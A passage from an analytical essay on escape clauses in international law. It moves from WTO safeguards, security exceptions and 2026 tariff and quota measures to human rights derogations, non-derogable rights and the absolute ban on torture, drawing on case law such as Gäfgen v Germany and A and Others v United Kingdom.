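Sykes thinks the original Article XIX avoided this problem because it tied the import surge to a recent tariff cut, so an investigator could ask what imports would have been without the cut. Decades later, that comparison is no longer meaningful, and neither is the question of what the negotiators foresaw. Grossman and Sykes ask how anyone could prove what the negotiators expected if most of them are dead.

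One explanation is that authorities lost because they wrote poor reports. The US International Trade Commission did not address unforeseen developments in its lamb investigation, and in the line pipe case it dismissed the slump in oil and gas drilling in a few lines. Argentina failed to discuss some of the injury factors that the Agreement on Safeguards lists. A careful authority could fix all of these faults, and the EU's rewritten steel findings and the solar ruling suggest that better reports do help.

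Both sides seem partly right. The wording makes little economic sense, but "impossible" is too strong, because an authority can still examine what lay behind the imports, such as foreign costs, exchange rates or new capacity abroad, and estimate how much each contributed. However, one unadopted panel report is weak evidence that a government can reliably meet the requirement, and in the steel case an authority recognised the problem, wrote a further report and still failed. Hoekman and Mavroidis (2023) likewise conclude that the case law undermined the agreement's aim of encouraging open, temporary protection. Sykes took no position on whether obstacles to safeguards are bad in themselves, but worried that governments would protect their industries by worse means.

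### Protection by other means

Anti-dumping duties were the obvious alternative. A government may impose them when foreign firms sell below their home price or below cost and so cause "material injury", a lower threshold than serious injury. Governments can target particular countries and companies, owe no compensation, and can renew the duties every five years without limit. WTO members have imposed more than 4,000 anti-dumping measures since 1995, compared with a few hundred safeguards. The safeguard rulings probably explain only part of that gap, because anti-dumping duties were already popular and had most of these advantages before the first ruling.

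GATT's security exception, Article XXI, is a more drastic option. It lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided the action concerns nuclear materials, military supplies, or a "war or other emergency in international relations". Unlike the safeguard rules, it has no time limit and requires no investigation or compensation. The phrase "which it considers" appears to let members judge for themselves, and for decades no panel ruled on how far that discretion extended.

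Ukraine challenged Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its use of the security exception. The panel held in Russia – Traffic in Transit (April 2019) that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. A member may define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must have some plausible connection to those interests. This is close to the light test that Schill and Briese had proposed. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency.

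In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium under Section 232 of its Trade Expansion Act, which covers imports that threaten national security, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps* explains. It defended them under GATT Article XXI. The EU, China and others called the tariffs safeguards in disguise and retaliated within months. But WTO panels held that the Agreement on Safeguards did not govern the tariffs, because its Article 11 excludes measures taken under other GATT provisions. A government can therefore largely choose which set of conditions its measures must meet.

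A tariff defended as a security measure may still fail the conditions of the GATT security exception. In December 2022 panels ruled against the United States in four cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs, finding that global overcapacity in the two metals was not an emergency in international relations. The United States appealed in January 2023 and kept the tariffs.

The appeals could not be heard because Washington had blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which lost its quorum in December 2019. Lawyers call such filings appeals "into the void", since a panel report has no binding force while it is under appeal. Nineteen WTO members announced a substitute appeal procedure by arbitration in April 2020, but the United States did not join. *The Perils of Institutional Rigidity* (Goldstein and Sykes, 2025) describes an "informal exit" of the United States from the WTO and attributes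 it to American frustration with an organisation that could neither update its rules nor relax its rulings. The safeguard cases fit that account, though they were only one of several American grievances.

### Tariffs and quotas in 2026

American tariff policy now mostly bypasses the safeguard procedure. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs that President Donald Trump announced in April 2025. Tariffs of 10 and 12.5 per cent on most imports replaced a temporary global duty that expired in July, according to Law360's *US To Impose Widespread Tariffs As Temporary Duties Expire*. On 25 November the administration announced further duties of 15 to 35 per cent on China, the EU, Taiwan and 11 other countries over alleged overproduction. These could cover about three-fifths of American imports, according to Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU,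 and more* (2026). Rainey's *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries* (2026) reported the day before that the expected legal basis was Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows retaliation against unfair trade practices. Overproduction abroad that harms domestic firms is a typical safeguard complaint, but framing it as an unfair practice avoids the serious injury test and time limits that apply to safeguards.

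The United States still uses safeguards for narrower categories of products. Tariffs on quartz surfaces, such as kitchen worktops, began on 15 August and reach 50 per cent on imports above an annual quota, according to Law360's *Trump Orders Quartz Tariffs Following ITC Recommendation*. The solar safeguard reached its eight-year limit in February. In August Trump ordered minimum prices and a 15 per cent tariff on products made from polysilicon, the main material in most solar panels, effective 4 December. The White House cited national security among its reasons, according to Global Times' *Trump signs executive order to impose 15 pct tariff on polysilicon products* (2026).

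The EU's steel safeguard also reached the eight-year limit and expired on 30 June 2026, but a regulation with higher barriers replaced it the next day. Shanghai Metals Market's *Twin Barriers Force a Trade Reset* (2026) puts the new duty-free quota at 18.35 million tonnes a year, about half the old one, and the duty above it at 50 per cent, double the old rate. The new quota also lacks the yearly loosening that the safeguard rules require. The Commission had proposed to renegotiate the EU's steel commitments under Article XXVIII of GATT, which lets a member change a tariff concession permanently if it offers compensation or accepts retaliation. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *EU halverer importkvoter for stål*, the Commission reserved half the quota for free-trade partners and said that a significant number of partners had provisionally accepted the arrangement.

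The EU's latest safeguard measure, on hybrid cars, comes close to reviving the export restraint. In September 2026, after reports that the EU wanted China to limit its hybrid exports, China's commerce ministry said such voluntary restrictions "seriously violate WTO rules" (quoted in Xinhua, *China firmly opposes so-called voluntary restrictions on hybrid vehicle exports to Europe*, 2026). But the two sides reached an understanding on 9 October, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, welcomed the fact that China had "accepted to moderate its exports" (reported in China Economic Review, *China agrees to half EU hybrid car exports*, 2026).

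Three weeks later the Commission opened a safeguard investigation, and on 1 December provisional quotas took effect for hybrids from every country. The Commission said the quotas implement the understanding with China, according to EUbusiness' *Commission imposes provisional import quotas on hybrid cars* (2026). The quotas run to 18 June 2027, the full 200 days allowed under the WTO Agreement on Safeguards, although provisional measures under that agreement should be tariffs.

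China's quota for those 200 days is 191,780 cars, equivalent to 350,000 a year and the largest of any country (Silva, 2026, *EU to impose quotas on hybrid car imports from 1 December*). The EU imported 302,000 Chinese hybrids in 2025 (Ma and Tao, 2026, *China, EU hybrid auto trade deal secures export growth*), so the quota lets China sell about 16 per cent more a year than it did then. The cut of more than half that Šefčovič announced is relative to projected sales. China also secured a promise that no other supplier would get a bigger quota.

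Article 11 explicitly bans "export moderation", including through "understandings", but it permits safeguard measures that meet the agreement's conditions. The quotas are therefore lawful only if the injury findings are sound on their own, and critics have good reason to doubt them because the deal preceded the investigation. China has reserved its right to bring a case, but it would be challenging an arrangement it helped negotiate, so a case from another country seems more likely. Yicai Global's *EU's Hybrid EV Probe Riles Key Trading Partners* (2026) reported that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye all objected to the investigation. The quotas now limit those countries' exports as well as China's.

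## Suspending human rights in a public emergency

A country that loses steel sales to an unlawful tariff can retaliate with a duty on the other country's oranges. Similar retaliation does not work for human rights treaties, because they protect people from their own governments, and a state cannot help detainees abroad by detaining its own citizens. A treaty that lets governments derogate from human rights therefore has to rely on outside review and on governments giving notice and reasons.

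Three major human rights treaties have a derogation clause: the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has 173 parties; the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe; and the American Convention on Human Rights, which had 24 parties in 2020. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights has no such clause.

### Three clauses compared

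Britain proposed the Covenant's derogation clause during talks that ran from 1947 to 1952. The United States and the Netherlands preferred a general clause allowing limits on rights. According to *Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19* (Comstock, 2026), negotiators worried that without a derogation clause, states at war would suspend the entire treaty without telling anyone. They insisted that states give reasons as well as notice, because governments had often abused emergency powers. The drafters of the European Convention based their clause on an early version of the Covenant's.

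| | Covenant, Article 4 | European Convention, Article 15 | American Convention, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Public emergency threatening the life of the nation | War or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation | War, public danger or other emergency threatening the state's independence or security |
| Official proclamation | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
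| Necessity | Only what the situation strictly requires | Same | Same, and only for as long as it requires |
| Other international law | Measures must be consistent with it | Same | Same |
| Discrimination | None based solely on race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin | Not mentioned | None on the same six grounds |
| Notice | Immediate; names the provisions and gives reasons | Keeps the Council of Europe "fully informed" of measures and reasons | Immediate; names the provisions, gives reasons and sets an end date |

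Each clause also lists rights that no emergency can suspend, such as freedom from torture.

The threshold for derogation is high because most rights already have limits built in. A government can ban a march to protect public health without derogating from the right of assembly. It needs to derogate only if it wants to go further than those limits allow.

Because a derogation must be consistent with the state's other obligations under international law, a condition in one treaty can also apply to derogations under another. In *Brannigan and McBride v United Kingdom* (1993), two men detained in Northern Ireland argued that Britain had never officially proclaimed an emergency. The European Convention does not require a proclamation, but the Covenant does, and Britain was a party to both. The European Court of Human Rights examined the argument and decided that the Home Secretary's statement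 to the House of Commons was sufficient.

The European clause has no rule against discrimination, but this has mattered less than one might expect because the Strasbourg court treats unjustified discrimination as a sign that a measure was not strictly required. The other two treaties list prohibited grounds of discrimination, but neither list includes nationality.

### How far the judges look

According to its *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights first examines whether a measure was lawful under the ordinary terms of the right. It considers whether the derogation was valid and covered the measure only if the measure was unlawful under those terms.

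In its first derogation case, *Lawless v Ireland* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Ireland's detention without trial of a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army. It defined a public emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. It also checked whether ordinary law would have been enough and whether detainees had safeguards against abuse.

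Most later cases took a similar approach to *Ireland v United Kingdom* (1978), which concerned Britain's internment of suspects in Northern Ireland. The court held that national authorities were better placed than international judges to decide whether an emergency existed and what it required. It therefore left them a "wide margin of appreciation", meaning broad room to make their own judgment.

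*Brannigan* shows how much room a state can have when it derogates. Britain had withdrawn its Northern Ireland derogation in 1984. In 1988 the court ruled in *Brogan* that Britain had broken the Convention by holding terrorism suspects for more than four days without bringing them before a judge. Instead of changing its law, Britain filed a new derogation and kept its power to hold suspects for up to seven days. The court accepted this in *Brannigan*, noting that detainees could challenge their arrest in court and could see a lawyer after 48 hours.

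The court set a limit in *Aksoy v Turkey* (1996). Turkey had also derogated, over the conflict with Kurdish militants in its south-east, and the court agreed that there was an emergency. But the police had held Zeki Aksoy for at least fourteen days without involving a judge or giving him real access to a lawyer, and the court could not see why the situation required that. The outcomes in *Brannigan* and *Aksoy* differed because of the length of detention and the safeguards that came with it, not because of whether an emergency existed.

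Judges have seldom rejected a government's claim that an emergency exists. After army officers seized power in Greece in April 1967, the new government claimed a public emergency. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against it. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which until 1998 examined complaints before they could reach the court, found that there had been no emergency. Greece left the Council of Europe to avoid a formal finding by the other governments and possible expulsion. It rejoined in 1974, after returning to democracy.

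The Strasbourg court reached the same conclusion about Armenia in 2021. Armenia had derogated for 17 days in March 2008 during election protests in its capital. The court held that the government had not produced evidence that the demonstrations threatened the life of the nation.

The Council of Europe's *Report on member States’ practice in relation to derogations from the ECHR* (2022) counts only three derogations that the European Court of Human Rights or the former commission found invalid: those of Greece, Armenia, and Britain in 2001. This looks very lenient next to the WTO's record on safeguards. However, as the court points out, nobody disputed the existence of an emergency in the cases on Northern Ireland and south-east Turkey, while four governments disputed it in detail in the Greek case. Some of the apparent deference may just reflect what the parties chose to argue.

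The court has also become stricter about what a derogation covers. It accepted that the attempted coup of 2016 was an emergency in Turkey. But in several cases it found that Turkish courts had ordered people detained before trial without any factual basis for suspicion. The derogation did not justify these detentions, because the emergency had not changed the provision the courts applied, which required evidence.

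France notified the Council of Europe in 2015 that it had declared a state of emergency to prevent further terrorist attacks. It then used its emergency powers to confine activists to their homes at night during that year's climate summit in Paris. In *Domenjoud v France* (2024), described in the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide sur l'article 15 de la Convention* (2025), the court held that France had not convincingly linked one activist's confinement to the fight against terrorism. The duty to give reasons therefore prevented France from using its derogation for a purpose it had not stated.

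### Britain's foreign suspects, 2001 to 2009

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British government wanted to remove foreigners it suspected of links to al-Qaeda. It could not deport them to countries where they risked torture, and it thought it lacked evidence it could use in a criminal trial. Article 5 of the Convention lets a state detain a foreigner who is awaiting deportation, but not one it has no prospect of deporting.

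Parliament passed the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act in December 2001. The Act allowed the Home Secretary to certify a foreign national as a suspected international terrorist and detain that person indefinitely without trial. Detainees could appeal to a special tribunal, which could hear secret evidence. They could also leave prison at any time if they left the country. On 18 December Britain notified the Council of Europe that it was derogating from Article 5, describing the threat as "a continuing one". The first arrests followed the next day.

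Under Britain's Human Rights Act 1998, a minister must "designate" a derogation for it to take effect in British courts, and both houses of Parliament must approve the designation within 40 days. The designation then lasts for up to five years.

The case reached the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, which sat with nine judges instead of the usual five. On 16 December 2004 they ruled for the detainees by eight to one. Only one judge, Lord Hoffmann, denied that there was an emergency threatening the life of the nation. Most of the others accepted the government's view of the danger and asked whether detaining only foreigners was a rational response to it. The government believed that some British citizens posed the same threat, but it was dealing with them without indefinite detention and had not explained why the same methods would not work for foreigners. It was also hard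 to see why Britain would let the foreign suspects leave and continue their activities abroad if they were so dangerous.

The judges quashed the order designating the derogation and declared the detention power incompatible with the Convention. They could not strike down an act of Parliament, so the men stayed in detention. In March 2005 Parliament replaced the power with "control orders", which restricted the movements and contacts of suspects of any nationality, and Britain withdrew its derogation.

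Eleven of the former detainees had meanwhile applied to the Strasbourg court, where the British government argued that its own highest court had decided the case wrongly. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the Strasbourg court said it would depart from a national supreme court's finding against its government only if that court had misapplied the Convention or reached a manifestly unreasonable conclusion. It agreed with the Lords that there had been an emergency and that the measures were disproportionate because they discriminated unjustifiably between foreigners and citizens. It found that Britain had unlawfully detained nine of the eleven and awarded them between €1,700 and €3,900 each, keeping the sums low because Britain had acted in response to an emergency.

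More than seven years passed between the notice and the final judgment, which came four years after the detention power had ended. The national court provided most of the useful review, although its ruling came three years after the first arrests. As with American steel tariffs, a government could use the measure for years before review was complete. Delay does more harm in detention cases, because a prisoner cannot recover lost time the way an exporter can usually recover from lost sales.

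### What the letters say

Notice makes a derogation public and alerts the other parties, who can bring a case. A government usually sends a letter with copies of its emergency laws and an explanation of their purpose, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). It may act before sending the letter, provided it delays no longer than necessary. Twelve days was soon enough in *Lawless*. The commission found three months too long in a 1958 case over British rule in Cyprus, and four months too long in the Greek case.

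Late notice of a derogation has had few consequences. In 1958 the European Commission of Human Rights did not annul the British derogation over its late notice, though it left open whether a serious enough delay could invalidate a derogation. According to the Council of Europe, most notices now arrive within days or weeks, but Ukraine took almost ten months to report measures of August 2014. Türkiye did not report one decree of March 2017 until December of that year.

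A state that gives no official notice of derogation at all has to defend its measures under the ordinary terms of the Convention. The commission refused to apply Article 15 to Turkey's conduct in Cyprus because Turkey had given no such notice.

The letters in which states announce derogations vary greatly in detail. Comstock reports that some of those sent to the UN run to several pages and specify the emergency, the regions affected and the duration, while others are a sentence or two long. In Europe, a state does not have to name the rights it is suspending. Serbia's letter on COVID-19 referred only to "certain obligations". Several governments have written that their measures "may" involve a derogation, which lets them keep the protection of Article 15 available without conceding that they need it.

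Vagueness about place in a derogation notice is riskier. Armenia's government tried to use its 2008 derogation to defend an arrest in the city of Gyumri, but the European Court of Human Rights rejected that defence because the notice covered only the capital.

### The pandemic

COVID-19 put nearly every government in the same emergency at the same time. Ten members of the Council of Europe derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights: Albania, Armenia, Estonia, Georgia, Latvia, Moldova, North Macedonia, Romania, San Marino and Serbia. Seven had ended their derogations for good by October 2020. Latvia derogated three times and Moldova twice. Georgia kept its derogation in place and in January 2022 extended the underlying law for another year.

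Many other European governments closed schools, banned gatherings and confined people to their homes without derogating. Several told the Council of Europe that they had considered derogating. Belgium, Lithuania and Poland concluded that the ordinary limits on rights, which mention public health, were sufficient. A Czech human rights official recommended derogating to give the government more freedom to act, but the foreign ministry disagreed, partly because most other EU members had decided against it. Latvia and Estonia faced similar facts but concluded that the ordinary limits were not sufficient. Courts had accepted health restrictions on individuals, but a blanket ban took no account of individual circumstances, and Latvia did not want to stretch the ordinary limits to cover it.

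The European Court of Human Rights has done little to settle the matter. In *Terheş v Romania* (2021), it held that Romania's lockdown did not amount to a deprivation of liberty, so it did not examine the derogation.

More than 100 countries declared emergencies during the pandemic, but fewer than 30 derogated from the Covenant. *Rethinking Derogations from Human Rights Treaties* (Helfer, 2021) reports that by early May 2020, half of the parties to the American Convention had suspended guarantees under it, compared with 21 per cent for the European Convention and 8 per cent for the Covenant.

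### Ukraine at war

Ukraine has derogated twice over Russian aggression. The first notice, which the Council of Europe registered in June 2015, concerned the fighting in the east. It covered the rights to liberty, a fair trial, private life and a remedy. The court did not rule on this derogation in *Khlebik v Ukraine* (2017) because neither side had asked it to.

The second notice came within days of the full invasion of February 2022 and was much broader. It added freedom of expression and assembly, property, education, movement and free elections, among other rights. *Human Rights in Times of Emergency* (Binder, Cerna and colleagues, 2025), a report for the International Law Association, quotes from the version Ukraine sent to the UN on 28 February, which announced curfews, controls on movement, the seizure of property for the needs of the state and, if necessary, the rationing of basic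 goods. In April 2024 Ukraine told the Council of Europe that it was dropping some rights from the list.

No one has seriously disputed that Ukraine faced an emergency. The open questions are whether particular measures are strictly necessary and for how long. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 15* page, whose guide dates from 31 August 2026, lists a French case of May 2024 as its newest addition, so the main rulings on the wartime derogation are probably still to come. Ukraine's legal position is nonetheless much stronger here than under the Mine Ban Treaty, which has no suspension clause, because the human rights treaties let it suspend some obligations in wartime while remaining bound by the rest.

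### Who derogates, and how they behave

In *Emergency and Escape* (2011), the best-known statistical study of derogation, Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss used global data on derogations and states of emergency from 1976 to 2007 to find out which governments file notices of derogation. Most states facing an emergency filed none. Those that did were more likely to be stable democracies or countries whose courts could check the executive. They argue that these governments derogate to show voters and judges at home that the restrictions are lawful and temporary, and so gain time to deal with the crisis.

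They also found a group of serial derogators, including Colombia, Israel, Turkey, Venezuela and the United Kingdom. However, counting notices can be misleading. Peru's constitution, for example, requires the government to renew an emergency every 60 days, and each renewal can produce another notice.

The pandemic did not fit this pattern well. Comstock analysed more than 70,000 daily observations of countries between January 2020 and February 2021. Derogations from the Covenant became more likely as global deaths rose and as the World Health Organization issued more statements, while the severity of the outbreak at home generally made no difference. If that is right, governments were responding more to worldwide alarm than to a measured threat to their own nation, which is the test under Article 4. But every country received the same statements on the same day, so their influence is hard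 to separate from that of other events at the time.

In *Pandemic Pass?*, Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss (2024) examined whether derogating governments behaved better. They compared 139 countries over 69 weeks from March 2020 and counted 23 that derogated from the Covenant, for an average of 41 days at a time. Their models estimate the probability of each outcome for a typical country with and without a derogation in force.

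| Outcome | With a derogation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted gatherings | Nearly 100% | 89–91% |
| Closed public transport, March 2020 | 73% | About 50% |
| Restricted movement, June 2021 | 54% | 18% |
| No problem with missing time limits | 86–89% | About 66% |

The first three rows show that governments mostly did what they had announced in their letters. The last row matters most, because it suggests that derogating governments were much more likely to put end dates on their emergency measures.

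The other results are weaker than the study's abstract suggests. Derogating states were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to avoid discriminatory measures altogether, but the gap had disappeared by June 2021. The study found no measurable difference in violations of rights that states may not suspend, and no sign that derogation prevented abuse by the police. The study suggests, as a possible explanation, that the officials who write to the UN have little control over the officers who enforce a curfew.

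The result on time limits does not show that derogating caused governments to set them. A government that already planned a short emergency risked little by sending a derogation letter. The study controls for the rule of law and civil liberties, but its human rights data were too coarse to compare each country before and after a derogation.

### Permanent emergencies

Critics of the system say that emergencies tend to last a long time and that courts allow this. Wallace (2020), in *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights*, counted 45 derogations in the Convention's history. They lasted an average of 1,437 days, or almost four years, from the first emergency measure to the last. The longest, over Northern Ireland, lasted 11,025 days, or more than 30 years.

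A few very long derogations raise that average. Georgia derogated for only 20 days over bird flu in 2006 and for a week in 2007, and most pandemic derogations lasted less than six months. The long ones mainly concern terrorism, which has no obvious end. The European clause doesn't require an end date, and in *A and Others* the Strasbourg court said its case law had never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary. Wallace accuses the court of "extreme deference" and of overlooking notices that were late or vague.

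Withdrawing a derogation does not always restore the suspended right. France ended its derogation in November 2017 after moving several emergency powers into ordinary law. French officials consider this an improvement because the new law came with stricter supervision by judges. Wallace argues that this is how emergency powers become normal. Both descriptions can be true, but Wallace's is a reason not to treat the end of a derogation as proof that a clause worked.

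Wallace proposes a new protocol to the Convention that would require states to review emergency measures domestically, write expiry dates into them and send fuller notices. It would also make clear that a state can derogate for military operations abroad wherever the Convention applies to them. Helfer proposes reforms in five areas: embeddedness, engagement, information, timing and scope. Some existing laws have tighter rules. The American Convention requires the notice to include an end date, and a 2018 law in the Dominican Republic is a rare example of national emergency legislation that requires the government to derogate.

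Expiry dates seem the most promising of these ideas, because a government must act to prolong the emergency, and they do not depend on a court that may take seven years to rule. But a parliament that is frightened, or that the government controls, can still renew an emergency indefinitely.

Tighter rules could also discourage governments from derogating at all. Defenders of derogation argue, much as the Covenant's negotiators did, that a government that feels threatened will restrict rights anyway, and that it is better for it to do so openly. People can learn from a notice which rights their government has suspended and why, and judges can hold the government to it, as they did with France. Binder and colleagues distinguish emergencies that a state declares and notifies from those it declares only at home and those it never declares. In the last group, perhaps nobody outside the government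 knows that special rules are in force.

This reply is persuasive up to a point, but the Strasbourg court has weakened the incentive to be open by letting a state obtain the benefit of a derogation without filing one. No state has ever derogated from the European Convention for a military operation abroad. In *Hassan v United Kingdom* (2014), British forces in Iraq had interned a man on grounds that Article 5 does not allow, and Britain had filed no derogation. The majority found no violation because it read Article 5 in the light of the Geneva Conventions, which permit internment in war. Several judges dissented, arguing that Britain could lawfully get that result only by derogating.

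## Rights that no emergency can suspend

All three treaties with a derogation clause list rights that governments cannot suspend in any emergency, even through a valid derogation. Four rights, including freedom from torture, appear on every list.

| Right that no state may suspend | European Convention (1950) | Covenant (1966) | American Convention (1969) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Yes, except deaths from lawful acts of war | Yes | Yes |
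| Freedom from torture and inhuman treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom from slavery and servitude | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No punishment under retroactive laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognition as a person before the law | No | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom of conscience and religion | No | Yes | Yes |
| No prison for failing to fulfil a contract | No | Yes | No |
| Rights of the family and the child, to a name and to a nationality | No | No | Yes |
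| Taking part in government | No | No | Yes |
| Court guarantees essential to the listed rights | No | No | Yes |

The European Convention on Human Rights has the oldest and shortest list of rights that cannot be suspended. Later protocols added a ban on trying someone twice for the same offence and, for the states that accept it, the abolition of the death penalty.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) gives two reasons for putting a right on the Covenant's list of rights that cannot be suspended. Some, such as the right not to be tortured, are listed because they are peremptory norms, which are rules of general international law that states cannot contract out of. Others are listed because no emergency could make it necessary to suspend them. For example, jailing people who cannot pay their debts would not help a state deal with a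 war or a flood.

The drafters of the American Convention probably also had coups and long states of emergency in mind when they protected the right to take part in government from suspension. By 1969, when the Convention was adopted, Alfredo Stroessner had ruled Paraguay under a state of emergency for fifteen years.

These differences matter less in Europe than they appear to in the table. A derogation must respect the state's other international obligations, so a European state that is also a party to the Covenant cannot suspend freedom of religion either.

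### Access to a judge

The American Convention protects the "judicial guarantees essential" to the listed rights, because a ban on torture does little for a prisoner who cannot reach a judge. The Convention does not name these guarantees, but the Inter-American Court of Human Rights did so in two advisory opinions in 1987.

In January the court held that governments may not suspend habeas corpus, the procedure by which a judge examines whether a detention is lawful. A judge who orders the police to produce a prisoner can see whether the prisoner is alive and unhurt, and the police can no longer hide the place of detention. The court had in mind the disappearances that several governments in the region had carried out or tolerated. In October, in reply to Uruguay, it extended the protection to any other effective remedy before a court and to the due process such remedies need. A government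 can still suspend the right to liberty and detain people on wider grounds than usual, but a judge must be able to check that it has stayed within its emergency powers.

The Covenant has no equivalent phrase, so the Human Rights Committee reached a similar result by inference. It reasoned that removing the procedures that protect a listed right suspends the right in practice. The committee also noted that humanitarian law guarantees parts of a fair trial even in armed conflict, and saw no reason to allow less in other emergencies. It concluded that only a court may convict someone of a crime, that the presumption of innocence always applies, and that detainees must always be able to challenge their detention. A trial that could end in a death sentence must meet all of the Covenant's fair trial rules.

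One can object that the states drafting the Covenant could have put the right to a fair trial on the list and did not. The committee's general comments carry weight but do not bind governments, and some do not follow them. Ukraine's 2015 derogation, for example, covered the right to a remedy, which the committee thinks no state can suspend. The Strasbourg court has also been less strict than the committee, and Binder and colleagues note that it has sometimes accepted remedies that do not involve a judge.

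### Suspending a right and limiting it

A right that cannot be suspended may still have limits. The Covenant allows restrictions on the public practice of religion if the law provides for them and they are necessary for purposes such as public health. During an epidemic, a government could close churches on that basis. Declaring an emergency would not make this easier, because the closures would still have to meet the same conditions. The right to life in the European Convention also has exceptions, including for police who use force that is "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence.

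The ban on torture has no such limits, so a government cannot suspend it or weigh it against other interests. Under Article 2(2) of the 1984 UN Convention against Torture, "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" can justify torture, including war, the threat of war, internal political instability or any other public emergency. Under Article 2(3), an order from a superior cannot justify it either.

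### A kidnapped child

The facts of *Gäfgen v. Germany* (European Court of Human Rights, 2010) come close to the standard hypothetical in which torture might save a life. On 30 September 2002 the Frankfurt police arrested Magnus Gäfgen, a law student who had collected the ransom for a kidnapped eleven-year-old boy. The next morning the deputy police chief, Wolfgang Daschner, thought the boy might still be alive, cold and without food. Although his heads of department had repeatedly opposed using force, Daschner ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain, and intended to carry out the threat if necessary. The officer told Gäfgen that a specialist was already on his way by helicopter. About ten minutes later Gäfgen, who had killed the boy on the day of the kidnapping, revealed where the body was.

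The trial court excluded everything Gäfgen had told investigators before the trial but admitted the body, the autopsy results and the tyre tracks found near the body. Gäfgen confessed again in court and received a life sentence. Daschner and the officer were convicted in another trial and received suspended fines of €10,800 and €3,600 respectively.

Nobody defended the threat in Strasbourg. Oette recalls in *Gäfgen before the European Court of Human Rights* that the German courts and both parties already agreed that the ban was absolute. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police were trying to save a child but held that their motive made no difference. It classed the threat as inhuman treatment rather than torture. It also found the fines "almost token" and too light to deter other officers, and criticised Daschner's later appointment as head of a police authority. But it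 held that the trial had been fair because the confessions obtained through the threat had been excluded, as the Human Rights Law Centre explains in *Threat of Torture during Interrogation Amounts to Inhuman Treatment*.

The ban therefore allowed the police no exceptions, but it left courts some discretion over the consequences of a breach. When the Frankfurt court admitted the body as evidence, it openly weighed the threat against the murder of a child.

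### Expelling dangerous people

The ban on torture also forbids a state from sending someone to a country where they face a real risk of it. Britain wanted to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, to India because it considered him a danger to national security. In November 1996 the Strasbourg court ruled against Britain by twelve votes to seven, holding that the ban protects suspected terrorists as much as anyone else (The Independent, *Sikh's expulsion would breach human rights*, 1996). The seven dissenters agreed that a state may never torture people itself. But they thought that when another government would do the harm, a state could weigh the risk to the deportee against the danger of letting that person stay. They also doubted that Chahal had shown a real risk.

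In *Saadi v Italy* (2008), Italy wanted to deport a man to Tunisia, where a military court had convicted him of terrorism offences in his absence. Britain joined the case as a third party and tried to revive the dissenters' argument, proposing that a more dangerous person should need stronger proof of the risk of torture. The judges unanimously rejected this, reasoning that being a threat to Italy did not make a man any less likely to be tortured in Tunisia.

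Absolute protection for one right can increase the pressure on governments to suspend another. The *Chahal* rule stopped Britain from deporting some of its foreign suspects after September 2001. Britain could not derogate from that rule, so it derogated from the Convention's right to liberty instead, as the European Court of Human Rights' *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* describes.

### The argument for absolute floors

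The usual case for an absolute floor is about how officials behave, and it has three premises.

Emergencies distort judgment because officials are frightened and short of time, and the public will blame them for doing too little. Daschner overrode his senior staff to try to rescue a boy who was already dead. If the law allowed torture only when officials were certain it would save a life, some would feel certain and be wrong. But the risk of poor judgment alone supports requiring a second opinion rather than a total ban. The American lawyer Alan Dershowitz, for example, proposed that judges issue warrants for torture in extreme cases.

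Exceptions also tend to spread, because a service that may use torture once has to prepare methods and train people, and it will then meet many cases that resemble the approved one. In 1987 an Israeli commission led by Moshe Landau accepted "moderate" physical pressure against terrorism suspects. Interrogators came to use violent shaking and painful positions regularly, until Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that the security service had no authority to do so. European police may kill to save a life, and that power hasn't made killing routine. But a police shooting leaves a body and usually leads to an inquiry, while an interrogator works in secret on a captive, which makes abuse harder to notice.

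Finally, an absolute ban on torture is easier to check than one with exceptions. An inspector has to establish what happened, but not whether the danger was great enough to justify it, a judgement that would depend on information the government controls. The inspector must still assess severity, because the European ban applies only to treatment that reaches a minimum level, which depends on how long the treatment lasted, its effects and sometimes the victim's age, sex and health.

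The main objection to an absolute rule is that following it can have terrible results. If hurting one guilty person would certainly save a thousand innocent people, it seems perverse to let the thousand die for the sake of a rule.

One reply is that torture violates human dignity, which no number of lives saved can outweigh. The European Court of Human Rights took roughly this view in *Gäfgen*, but this reply will not persuade anyone who thinks it matters how many lives are saved.

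Another reply is that the example assumes knowledge nobody has in practice. The police in Frankfurt had the right man, and their threat made him tell the truth, so coercion can work. But they did not know whether the victim was still alive.

Others would keep the ban and deal with the extreme case afterwards. The Israeli judges left open the possibility that an interrogator on trial could plead necessity. The Frankfurt court rejected that defence but imposed only very light fines. However, officials who expect leniency effectively have an exception to the ban, which is why the Strasbourg court objected to the fines.

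The argument from official behaviour seems the strongest. On this argument, the rule may give the wrong answer in some rare case, but officials with power to make exceptions would go wrong more often. An imagined bomb scenario does not refute this, though evidence that real exceptions had stayed rare would count against it.

### Changing the definition

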